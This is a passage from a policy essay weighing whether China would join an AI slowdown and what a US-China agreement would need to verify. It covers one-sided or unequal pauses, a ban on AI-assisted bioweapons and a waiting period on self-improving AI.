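There are good reasons to expect China to refuse a slowdown. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026). Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate aimed to contain China (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). Amodei's proposal gives that claim some support, since it would preserve the American lead and keep export controls while talks go on. If both countries slowed down equally, China would stay behind for longer. Salib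 argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept permanent second place and that the United States would have to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal.

But the US government has not publicly made a concrete offer for China to turn down. China's foreign ministry was responding to an essay by a company's chief executive. Trump had indicated that he wasn't interested in pacing, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the Americans were the ones refusing. Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI.

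Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position reflects current politics and may change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that somebody has to convince China of the danger first. Sharing evidence about incidents is therefore more valuable than it looks, since a government that doubts the danger has no reason to slow down to avoid it.

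American companies could also learn more about whether China would stop by pausing first for a limited time. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends pauses that end if nobody else follows. If the leading American developers stopped for two months and Chinese developers kept going, a nine-month lead would shrink to about seven. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and resume as slowly as the competition allowed if negotiations failed. China's response to a two-month pause would be better evidence than anyone has now about whether it would accept a treaty. But two months might be too short for Beijing to decide anything, and a refusal to stop in that time wouldn't prove that China would reject a treaty.

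Negotiators also don't have to ask for equal restraint. If the Americans moved at half speed and the Chinese at three-quarters, a nine-month gap would take three years to close, and the Americans would gain 18 months for safety work, twice what they could get by slowing down alone. Beijing would have a reason to agree because China would catch up, but Washington would have to accept losing a lead that Amodei wants to keep.

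### What each agreement would have to check

The agreements Amodei has discussed range from a narrow ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to limits on AI that improves itself. The wider the agreement, the more a country could gain by cheating, and the more intrusive the checks would have to be.

| Agreement | Amodei's position | What the other side would need to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Applauds the steps towards one | Very little, though a country could stay silent |
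| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Thinks the two countries could probably sign one | Whether released models refuse to help; secret state programmes are much harder to detect |
| Limit on self-improving AI | Proposes a waiting period in US law; an international version could copy it | Which models do research inside each company, and since when |
| Temporary halt | Might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubts it would last | That nobody is running a large training run in secret |

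A ban on biological weapons needs the least trust between the two governments because neither gains much from letting terrorists make them. Each side's experts could test the other's public models. Open-weight models are the hardest to control because users can remove the safeguards after downloading them. An effective ban would therefore have to cover what developers may publish.

A limit on self-improvement is much harder to check. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version, which the group thinks would gain about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. To verify compliance, inspectors would need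 access to a company's internal records, and neither government seems at all likely to admit the other's inspectors to its best laboratories. The kind of shared evaluators that could check American companies would first have to win both governments' trust.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for research. This would be somewhat easier to check, because large data centres use a great deal of electricity and satellites can see them. But an observer who knows that a data centre is running can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

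The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), Amodei favors a mix of national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation rather than a halt.

The two governments could start work on verification before they agree on any limit. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the governments use their existing dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust between the two sides. American companies could test some verification methods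 on one another first, since they too would need to know whether a competitor was secretly training a larger model.
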